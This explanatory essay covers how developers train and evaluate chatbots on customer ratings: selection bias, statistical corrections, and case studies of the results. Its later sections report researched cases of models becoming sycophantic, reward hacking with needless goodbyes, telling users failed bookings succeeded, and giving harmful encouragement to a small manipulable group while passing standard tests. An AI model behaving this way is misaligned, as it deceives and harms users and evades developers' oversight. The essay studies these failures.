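The next version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the runs that used the true outcome. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp does not settle what caused the decline.

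In the other setting, a customer-service simulation, interpreting reactions more accurately couldn't solve the problem, because the model had to change bookings and orders in a database that the customer never saw. Customers sincerely thanked it for work it hadn't done, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures. After learning from customers, the larger of the two models completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also made it worse overall, reducing its score to 13%. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where the model completed 35% after learning from true outcomes and 2% after learning from customers.

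Kongsilp concludes that a developer should trust a customer's judgment only when the customer can check the result, and otherwise combine it with evidence that someone can verify. The study used small models and artificial customers, but an experiment with 200 people supports the rule. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave participants a shopping requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had them ask a chatbot about the available products. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. For a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5. The same people rated the same conversations both times, so the drop shows how much their first ratings had depended on not knowing the outcome.

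The subscriber with the lease is in the same position as those shoppers were before they learned the outcome. She can check whether the lease contains the clause the answer cites, but not whether it would hold up in a dispute. She may find out months later, but by then she probably won't go back to change her rating.

Customers can't fully check code either. A programmer can see that a login page works and still miss a flaw that lets strangers in, so her keeping the code is weak evidence that it is secure. The developer therefore has to consider which parts of an answer the customer could check, as well as the kind of task.

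A customer who follows medical advice and feels fine may still not know whether the advice was good. Suppose a customer asks a model whether he can take two medicines together, gets a yes, and takes them without any trouble. If the combination harms one person in fifty, 49 out of 50 customers could honestly report that the bad advice worked. A pharmacist could have caught the error by looking up the combination.

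## Which customers rate, and how far does that distort the result?

Developers see only the ratings that customers choose to give, and most customers rarely give one. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a chatbot that Google's programmers use in their code editor. Over nine weeks, 372 regular users had about 6,300 conversations with it. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of its 36,000 answers (0.6%), and did so in about 2% of the conversations.

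Meta got more ratings for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that 31% of users gave a thumbs up or down at least once in the first three and a half months. But only 19% of conversations included a rating, and only about 4% of the chatbot's messages received one, so a product's rating rate can depend heavily on whether one counts people, conversations or messages. BlenderBot's visitors had come to try an experimental chatbot, which probably made them more willing to give feedback than people who are trying to get work done.

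A low rating rate would do little harm if the raters were a random sample of customers, since a thousand ratings would then measure approval to within about 3 percentage points. But the probability that a user rates an answer, called the rating propensity, depends on who the user is, what they asked and what they thought of the answer.

### Which people, which conversations, which moment

A minority of users gave all of BlenderBot's thumbs ratings. The chatbot wrote about 12 messages in an average conversation. If the ratings had been spread randomly across messages, and every conversation had been that long, about 42% of conversations would have contained at least one. Only 19% did, and those had two or three each. Uneven conversation lengths explain part of the gap, but a minority of people evidently rate out of habit.

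Some raters were also hostile. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of conversations as adversarial because a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. Many users in these conversations were insulting the chatbot or trying to trick it. Users gave a thumbs-up to 1.5% of the chatbot's messages in adversarial conversations, compared with 2.6% in ordinary ones, and gave fewer thumbs-down as well.

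The same person also rates some conversations and not others. The subscriber with the lease might rate that answer because a lot depends on it, but not rate any of the forty recipes she asks for in the same month. Longer conversations also give users more chances to rate. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of users' messages, and found that negative conversations ran to about 10 turns, positive ones to 6 and neutral ones to 4. If users rated 0.6% of answers whatever they thought of them, a 10-turn conversation would have a 5.8% chance of being rated at least once, and a 4-turn one 2.4%. Negative conversations would then be overrepresented among the rated ones, even though users were no more likely to rate a bad answer than a good one.

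Customers often rate an answer before they know whether it worked, and the people rating a product change over time. *Self selection* (2012), a study of product reviews, points out that early buyers may care about different features from later ones, so their reviews can mislead later buyers even if every review is truthful. Unhappy customers also leave, which would raise a chatbot's approval among those who remain. At Google, programmers who stopped using the chatbot in the second month had tended to write more negative messages in the first, although the correlation was weak (0.15).

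People with lukewarm opinions often don't post them. In 2005, more than 70% of Amazon's ratings for books, DVDs and videos were four or five stars, and most of the rest were one star. But when everyone in an experiment had to review the same music CD, most opinions were moderate; 3% gave it five stars and 7% gave it one. Amazon's ratings leaned towards praise partly because people mostly buy things they expect to like. Chatbot ratings don't necessarily lean the same way, and BlenderBot's were split almost evenly between thumbs up and thumbs down.

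### How 85% approval can look like 36%

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and 85,000 of them satisfy the customer. Satisfied customers rate 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied ones 5%. The developer receives

85,000 × 0.005 = 425 thumbs-up

15,000 × 0.05 = 750 thumbs-down

Of the 1,175 ratings, 425 are positive, so apparent approval is 36%. Every customer who rated was honest, but the developer still concludes that most of the model's answers are bad.

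The distortion follows a simple rule:

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = (satisfied / dissatisfied) × (propensity if satisfied / propensity if dissatisfied)

In this example, there are 5.67 satisfied customers for every dissatisfied one, but a satisfied customer is only a tenth as likely to leave a rating as a dissatisfied one. The developer therefore gets 0.57 thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, so 36% of ratings are thumbs-up. If both groups were twice as likely to rate, the developer would get twice as many ratings, but the share of thumbs-up would still be 36%.

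If the developer knew the propensities, it could correct the bias with inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each rating as 1 divided by the probability of receiving it. A satisfied customer had a 0.5% chance of rating, so each thumbs-up represents 200 satisfied customers. A dissatisfied customer had a 5% chance, so each thumbs-down represents 20 dissatisfied ones. The weighted totals are 425 × 200 = 85,000 satisfied customers and 750 × 20 = 15,000 dissatisfied ones, which gives the correct approval rate of 85%.

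The developer doesn't know the propensities, however, because it can't see how many satisfied customers stayed silent. It knows only that 100,000 answers produced 425 thumbs-up and 750 thumbs-down. All of the following situations would produce exactly those numbers:

| True satisfaction | Satisfied customers who rate | Dissatisfied customers who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.85% | 1.5% |
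| 85% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.45% | 15% |

More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help the developer choose between the rows. It will estimate approval at 74% if it guesses that dissatisfied customers are 5 times as likely to rate, and at 92% if it guesses 20 times. It needs outside information, such as answers from a random sample of customers whom it presses to respond.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot is safer than measuring one. If a new version satisfies 88% of customers, and satisfied and dissatisfied customers are each as likely to leave a rating as before, apparent approval rises from 36% to 42%. The developer picks the right version but thinks the improvement is twice as large as it is.

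A reward model can still be useful when satisfied customers rate less often than dissatisfied ones. If they are always a tenth as likely to rate, a classifier trained only on rated answers will score every answer too low by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) on the log-odds scale. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, and training depends mostly on the ranking.

The distortion is more dangerous when a feature of the answer changes which customers rate. Suppose the new version satisfies no more customers than the old one but ends each answer with a friendly remark, which prompts satisfied customers to rate 0.7% of the time instead of 0.5%. The developer now gets 595 thumbs-up and 750 thumbs-down, and apparent approval rises to 44%. That is higher than the apparent approval of the version that satisfied 88% of customers, and a reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score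 friendly remarks highly.

### What BlenderBot's thumbs missed

BlenderBot offers a rare chance to estimate how likely users are to rate good and bad messages, because Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge samples of both the rated and unrated messages it sent. At least two of three crowdworkers judged 82.5% of the unrated messages good, compared with 90% of the messages users had liked. For messages users had disliked, the share ranged from 38% to 71%, depending on the reason the user had given.

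If those shares hold across all 2.7 million messages, users rated about 3.3% of the good messages and 6.8% of the bad ones. They were roughly twice as likely to rate a bad message, a much smaller gap than the tenfold difference in the example above.

Even so, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the chatbot look worse than the crowdworkers' verdicts did. About 48% of the ratings were thumbs up, whereas the crowdworkers' verdicts imply that 82% of all messages were good. Part of the gap arose because users tended to rate worse messages, only 68% of which were good by the crowdworkers' standard. The rest came from disagreement, as the crowdworkers approved of about half of the messages that users had disliked.

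Those users weren't necessarily wrong, because they knew what they had wanted. Some of the disagreement may also reflect another form of selection, if other users were happy with similar messages and didn't click. In either case, knowing how likely users were to rate good and bad messages would not have been enough to correct the developer's result, since weighting the thumbs by those probabilities raises apparent approval only from 48% to 54%.

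### Estimating approval without the propensities

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tries to correct the bias with a Bayesian model. Such a model starts with a prior, which is a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity, and narrows that range as data comes in.

Their method first sorts conversations into topics by the similarity of the prompts. Each topic has three unknowns, which are the share of satisfactory answers, how often satisfied users rate and how often dissatisfied users rate. The developer has only two useful counts per topic, the number of ratings and the number that were positive. These give two equations, which can't determine three unknowns, and this is the problem in the table above. The model therefore assumes that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely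 to rate, with a wide margin around both figures. It assumes very little about how good the answers are. Finally, it averages the results across topics, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations, rated or not.

Morandi and Viswanathan, of the networking company Cisco, had no real user ratings for their test, so they simulated them. They took answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored each answer from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory. For each topic, they randomly set the probability that a satisfied user would leave a rating at between 2% and 12%, and they made dissatisfied users up to 10 times as likely to leave one.

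The true share of satisfactory answers was 62.5%. These were the main estimates:

| Method | Estimate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 26% | 36 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting by topic | 38% | 25 |
| Bayesian model with a loose prior on propensities | 30% | 32 |
| Bayesian model with the informed prior | 55% | 7.7 |

Inverse-propensity weighting failed here because it used one probability of rating for each topic. This corrected for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for dissatisfied users being more likely to rate than satisfied users within the same topic.

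The informed model did much better, and its 95% interval contained the true value in all 50 runs of the simulation. But in the main test the interval ran from 38% to 72%, so a developer could tell from it that the 26% was wrong, but not whether last week's update had helped. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the model corrected for a bias that didn't exist and was off by 12.5 points, while the plain average was off by only 2.5.

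The test also favoured the model, because the prior for satisfied users was centred on 7%, exactly the middle of the range from which the simulation drew their propensities. A developer with real customers would have to estimate that figure another way. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest working it out from the thumbs counts by provisionally assuming that half of all answers are satisfactory. For the chatbot with 425 thumbs-up and 750 thumbs-down, this gives the 50% row of the table, where dissatisfied customers are 1.8 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. The true figure is 10 times. This chatbot satisfies 85% of its customers, which is outside the 30% to 70% range of true quality that the researchers argue their margins are wide enough to cover, so the prior would pull the estimate well below the truth.

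They also cite a real system whose ratings implied 34% quality when its "recovered" quality was 83%. Both figures come from an earlier publication that Morandi co-wrote, and the 83% is an estimate. No one has yet shown that the method works on real ratings of a system whose true quality is known.

### Why more ratings don't fix it

Collecting more ratings reduces the ordinary margin of error. With 1,175 ratings, the developer in the example would report approval of 36%, plus or minus 3 points. With a hundred times as many customers and ratings, it would report 36%, plus or minus 0.3 points, but true approval would still be 85%.

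Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error. If f is the fraction of the population that responds, then

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The last term, σ, measures how much opinions vary. If everyone agreed, any single response would be enough. The middle term shrinks as more people respond, from about 10 when 1% respond to 1 when half do and 0.1 when 99% do. The first term, ρ, is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether she responds. Random sampling keeps this correlation close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people choose for themselves whether to respond.

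In the example, ρ is −0.15, the middle term is 9.2 and σ is 0.36. Their product is an error of −49 points, the difference between 85% and 36%.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey, he estimated that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, a survey of 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would have been no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

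The equivalent random sample can be worked out from the fraction and the correlation alone:

equivalent random sample = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

The formula doesn't include the size of the population. If a chatbot's customer base grows tenfold while the same fraction of customers rate with the same correlation, the developer gets ten times as many ratings but learns nothing more about overall approval. In the worked example, the formula gives about 0.5, so the 1,175 ratings are a worse guide to approval than the opinion of one customer picked at random.

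BlenderBot's figures are nearly as bad. If crowdworkers had judged all 107,000 messages that users rated with a thumbs up or down, their verdicts would have been about as good a guide to the chatbot's overall quality as verdicts on eight random messages. This comparison excludes any disagreement between crowdworkers and users, so it reflects only the effect of which messages users chose to rate.

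Selection bias would matter little if customers rated nearly every chatbot answer, but they rate a few percent at best. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that a sample of 99% of the population has almost no error even if its selection is somewhat biased, but that it is very hard to overcome even a small bias with a sample that is merely big.

Meng's result is about averages. A sample that measures overall approval poorly can still be useful for training a reward model to identify better answers. Xu and colleagues trained one version of a reward model on users' thumbs ratings and another on crowdworkers' judgments. The thumbs version agreed with crowdworkers on 80.7% of test messages and the crowdworker version on 88.8%, although the researchers had about four times as many thumbs ratings as judgments. The test favored the crowdworker version because it used crowdworkers'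 judgments as the right answers. Training on both kinds of data, after removing users who seemed unreliable, raised agreement only to 89.2%.

### What access credits change

Paying for ratings should narrow the gap between how likely satisfied and dissatisfied customers are to rate, because both now have the same extra reason to click. Suppose credits raise the propensities in the worked example to 10% for satisfied customers and 12% for dissatisfied ones, and everyone still rates honestly. The developer gets 8,500 thumbs-up and 1,800 thumbs-down, for an apparent approval of 82.5%, close to the true 85%. By Meng's measure, these 10,300 ratings are worth about 208 random ones, up from half of one without credits. But the developer might get 208 random ratings more cheaply by inviting random customers and paying them well.

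Apparent approval also rose from 36% to 82.5% with no change to the chatbot. A team that introduced credits in the same month as a new model could easily attribute such an increase to the model.

Credits also bring a new distortion, since they attract heavy users first. Take a different chatbot, where 80% of customers are light users, of whom 70% are satisfied, and 20% are heavy users, of whom 90% are satisfied. True approval is

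0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74%

If heavy users supply 80% of the ratings, the developer sees

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 90% = 86%

Each group has reported its opinion accurately, but most of the ratings come from people who already like the product. The result therefore makes the product look too good, whereas the earlier error made it look bad. A developer that trained on these ratings would also learn mainly from those people, and might miss whatever is putting off the light users.

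Whether 86% is the right figure depends on what the developer wants to know. If each heavy user asks 16 times as many questions as a light user, heavy users receive 80% of the answers, and 86% is the correct approval rate per answer. The approval rate per customer is still 74%. A company worried about losing subscribers should use the 74%, while one deciding which model handles its traffic best might reasonably prefer the 86%.

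This distortion is easier to correct than the earlier one, because the developer can see how much each customer uses the product. It can calculate approval separately for light and heavy users and weight each group by its share of customers, which recovers the 74%. This method, called post-stratification, works only if the light users who rate resemble the light users who don't. They may differ, because a light user who wants credits enough to rate may be about to start using the product heavily.

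### How much groups differ in what they like

Reweighting matters only if the groups disagree. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) measured that disagreement in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They used HUMAINE, a project of Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to compare 28 chatbots. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, then weighted the results to match census figures.

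Age affected the rankings most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and came first overall. A developer whose raters were mostly in their twenties could choose a model that older customers would rank much lower.

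Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so some of the movement in rank is probably noise, but noise doesn't readily explain why age mattered about twice as much as the other two divisions. Prolific also sells access to carefully selected participants, so it has an interest in showing that selection matters. It has published the data, so others can check, and has kept collecting more. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports 174,000 HUMAINE votes on 33 models. It also reports substantial differences between groups in the votes on Arena, whose voters are self-selected.

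Older participants declared ties more often than the youngest group (12.5% compared with 9.7%). On trust, ethics and safety, all participants together declared a tie 65% of the time. Petrova and colleagues suggest either that ordinary conversations seldom bring out those qualities or that the models are similar. If the first explanation is right, even a perfectly representative set of customers would provide little information about safety, because few of their conversations would test it.

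HUMAINE also doesn't separate people who use chatbots all day from those who use them twice a month, which is the division that matters most for access credits. A developer could make that comparison from its own records, but it often won't know its customers' ages, and then it can't weight by age.

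## What happens to a model trained on its customers' approval?

A model trained on its customers' approval gets better at winning approval. It also becomes more useful if customers approve of the answers that serve them best, but they don't always. The subscriber with the lease, for example, may sincerely approve of an answer that wrongly tells her she can leave early.

### Does approval follow the customer's interest?

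Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, might distort what people believe, value or do. They had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from a week in December 2025, rating each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. These are the upper two levels:

| Risk | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
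| Distorted beliefs | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot, or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgments | The user regularly asks Claude what is right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

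A conversation can reach these levels without harming anyone. For example, someone who lets Claude write every message of a courtship may be delighted with the result. Even the most common severe risk, distortion of beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

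The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, the conversations they flagged as moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. Ratings were above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but far below average where users seemed to have made judgments or taken actions that went against their own values. The low ratings are unsurprising, because the classifier often recognized these cases by the user's regret, and someone who writes "it wasn't me" about a message she sent is already unhappy. Developers can therefore use thumbs ratings to detect harm that the customer notices during the conversation, but not harm she doesn't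 notice, such as when she comes to believe her neighbours are spying on her and thanks Claude for confirming it.

These results don't prove that customers prefer answers that mislead them. Users were rating whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a Claude that challenged them. The people who rate are also self-selected. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, which suggests that flagged conversations didn't score well only because few of them involve code, where failures are obvious. Their classifier is another weakness, because it was tested leniently. Its labels were within one level of human labels more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a classifier that labelled every mild case as moderate could pass that test and still flag many conversations wrongly.

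To test what people prefer, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, randomly assigned 2,405 people to receive either sycophantic or more critical replies about a personal conflict. In two of their three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had sided against the poster, while GPT-4o's responses had supported the poster. In the other experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

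Depending on the experiment, participants who got sycophantic replies were 25% to 62% more convinced that they were right and 10% to 28% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues covers two of the experiments. In both, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Fortune (2026) reports that participants found sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies about equally objective, so they may not have noticed the flattery.

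In the live chats, nobody had established who was to blame for the conflict, so some participants may have deserved the support they got. In the imagined dilemmas, the sycophantic replies contradicted the forum's verdict, and participants still rated them higher. All the participants filled in a questionnaire after a single exchange. A customer who relies on a chatbot for months might tire of flattery or come to depend on it.

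### How training enlarges a small preference

A 9% difference in average ratings may seem too small to spoil a chatbot, but training can amplify it. Suppose customers choose a flattering answer over a plain one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on their choices will score the flattering answer 0.2 higher. The chat model then trains on those scores, with the usual penalty for drifting. If training finds the best possible balance between the score and the penalty, the result is

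new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. For a model that starts out flattering half the time, the formula gives:

| Penalty strength β | Share of answers that flatter after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

The customers have the same mild preference for flattery in every row. When the penalty is weak, the model flatters almost everyone, including the many customers who would have chosen the plain answer. Real training rarely reaches the ideal balance, and answers differ in more ways than flattery, but a weaker penalty still leads to more flattery.

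A reward model trained on broader data may not share customers' taste for validation. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 360 prompts that invited Claude to confirm a claim or make a personal decision, collected 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick the best from increasingly large groups of answers. The share of chosen answers that confirmed the claim or made the decision hardly changed as the groups grew, so the reward model showed little preference for or against them. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference. Still, the result suggests that a developer can keep customers' taste for validation from dominating its rewards.

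### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update, fully released on April 25, 2025, is the best-known case of a commercial model going wrong after being trained partly on customers' approval. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs ratings, a different way of using the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

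Changing how the two rewards are weighted can have this effect even if neither reward changes. Suppose the primary reward scores flattering answers 0.3 lower than plain ones, and the thumbs reward scores them 0.2 higher. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out flattering half the time, weights of 0.9 on the primary reward and 0.1 on thumbs reduce flattery to 8% of answers. Equal weights reduce it to 38%, and weights of 0.3 and 0.7 raise it to 62%. OpenAI published neither its weights nor the result of training the same update without the thumbs reward, so these numbers are invented, and the public can't tell how much of the flattery came from customers' ratings.

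OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But those tests measured thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. OpenAI was therefore checking the model partly against the same kind of approval it had used in training, so a flattering model could be expected to do well. Measuring use wouldn't necessarily have exposed the problem either, because the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they would return to the sycophantic model.

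Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, mostly in its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it either. The company released the model because it gave more weight to good results from users than to the testers' unease.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use, including users' feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Customers' reactions helped reveal the problem as well as cause it. Employees who read complaints can look into the reasons for them, while a reward model reduces customers' feedback to one number per answer.

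OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases because of a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let interested users try some models early and give direct feedback. These volunteers may notice more than ordinary users, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that they could also enjoy the flattery and report no problems.

### What Meta got for its hearts

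Meta's experiment with heart reactions is more informative than OpenAI's account because Han and colleagues trained three versions of the same model and changed only the weight given to hearts. They chose hearts because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, and this link was somewhat stronger than the one for thumbs-up. A company wants users to return, but the link doesn't show that users give more hearts to better answers.

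In all three versions, the annotators' reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and their reward for safety had a weight of 0.3. Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
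| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

Han and colleagues state in their introduction that the new models maintained helpfulness and safety, but both declined in their own results. The helpfulness score fell by 16% in the version that weighted hearts most heavily. That percentage is hard to interpret because only differences between such scores are meaningful. If the averages behave like the scores of two single answers, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. The model became noticeably worse by the annotators' standard but was far from useless. Some customers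 may have considered the trade-off worthwhile, since the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The new models were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of an answer and tended to end the conversation. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When a user kept typing gibberish, it kept saying goodbye. This is reward hacking, because the model learned to say goodbye, which often accompanies user satisfaction but doesn't cause it.

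The goodbyes themselves explain little of the gain. If a message containing "bye" is twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the number of hearts. Most of the other 26 points probably came from the warmer tone, but part may come from Meta's decision to measure hearts per message. If a user leaves one heart at the end of a conversation, cutting the conversation from ten messages to eight raises the rate by 25%. Han and colleagues don't report how long conversations lasted with each version, so the size of this effect is unknown.

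Before Meta trained a model on the heart classifier, the classifier predicted A/B test results very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. None of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so they had no particular tendency to exploit the classifier's mistakes. The classifier was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down proper refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request.

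Han and colleagues controlled the problem mainly by keeping the weight on hearts low. They suggest that a future version could reward hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. The model would then get no reward for a pointless goodbye, but it could still get one for a false answer that impressed the annotators.

### Why Meta stopped training its characters directly on reactions

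Another Meta team ran into similar problems with the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of them developed after the public launch in July 2024. The team wanted people to use the characters more, and it measured how many people engaged and how much. Seven of the eight later versions improved on the model they replaced.

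The team trained classifiers to predict several reactions, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down, hearts and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. In a small study, the classifiers for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation mostly agreed with the main reward model, which the team had trained on annotators' comparisons. But the team also found four biases in the reactions, so it concluded that such classifiers were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

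People tend to give a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to a clarifying question. A classifier trained on their clicks therefore scores a long answer higher than a question, even when the question is the better reply. For example, a good adviser asked about a lease would want to know where the tenant lives before answering. Cursor's coding model wasn't penalized for asking questions, and it learned to favor them over answers.

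People also often click thumbs-up while exchanging thanks and good nights at the end of a conversation, so the classifier learns to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy, and it also resembles the goodbyes in Meta's other experiment.

The remaining biases let a classifier predict users' reactions while learning little about the answers themselves. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so the classifier can identify the use and predict the reaction from that. It also relies too much on whether the user seemed happy in earlier messages, so a poor answer in a cheerful conversation may get a high score.

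Version 12 was the team's clearest failure. The number of people engaging barely changed (+0.05%), the amount they engaged fell by 2.9%, and the model's answers were full of emojis. Yet on prompts from real users, one of the team's reward models rated the new version's answers above the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Version 12 had learned to score well with the reward model on the kind of conversation used to train it, but the improvement didn't carry over to people.

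Nie and colleagues blame version 12's failure on a reward model that was overfitted to user traffic, and they connect the failure to the reaction classifiers in only one sentence. A reward model trained on annotators' judgments can fail in the same way, so version 12 doesn't prove that training on customers' reactions fails.

After version 12, the team treated a win rate above 65% as a warning and aimed for about 60%. It also limited the use of reactions to helping choose training examples. The team has its models write several answers to a real user's prompt, and a reward model picks the best. The classifiers for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation now contribute to that ranking. The chat model learns to imitate the winning answers, but it never trains directly to raise the predicted number of reactions.

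The damage should be limited because the classifiers only choose among answers that the models already give, and their scores are only one of several factors in the choice. But picking the best of several answers isn't a safeguard in itself. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four, but they repeated this over roughly 10,000 training steps with hearts as an explicit goal, and their model still learned to say goodbye. Later versions of Meta's characters improved engagement again, but the team had also lowered its target for win rates and changed its instructions to annotators to reduce emojis, so it isn't clear how much the new use of reactions helped.

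Engagement also has limits as a final test. It revealed the problem with version 12 because people used the characters less, but it would probably miss the problem with a character that people return to because it always agrees with them.

### Manipulating only the customers who reward it

A model that flatters everyone is fairly easy to notice, as OpenAI found within a weekend. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training on approval could also produce a model that misbehaves with only a few people.

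Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, over several rounds of simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and decided what to approve. In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, people seeking therapy-like support were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and approved when the model encouraged them to give in. The model gave them sensible advice at first but learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

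Most people seeking support presumably don't approve of being encouraged to take drugs. The researchers therefore divided the simulated users into a "gameable" group, who approved of harmful encouragement, and a majority who preferred good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

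Suppose the gameable 2% of users approve only of encouragement and the other 98% approve only of honest advice. A model that always gives honest advice gets 98% approval, and one that always encourages gets 2%. A model that can tell the groups apart and responds to each accordingly gets 100%, so training favors it. The developer would see approval rise two points above that of the always-honest model, and about 98 of every 100 conversations it sampled would look fine.

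Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change in a model trained with 2% gameable users, which scored about the same as before training. The tests presumably contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations from the training data, which an outside evaluator usually can't do.

The researchers' remedies only partly worked. Mixing standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the published tests, so a developer might have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying and started talking people out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to recognize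 as harmful. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

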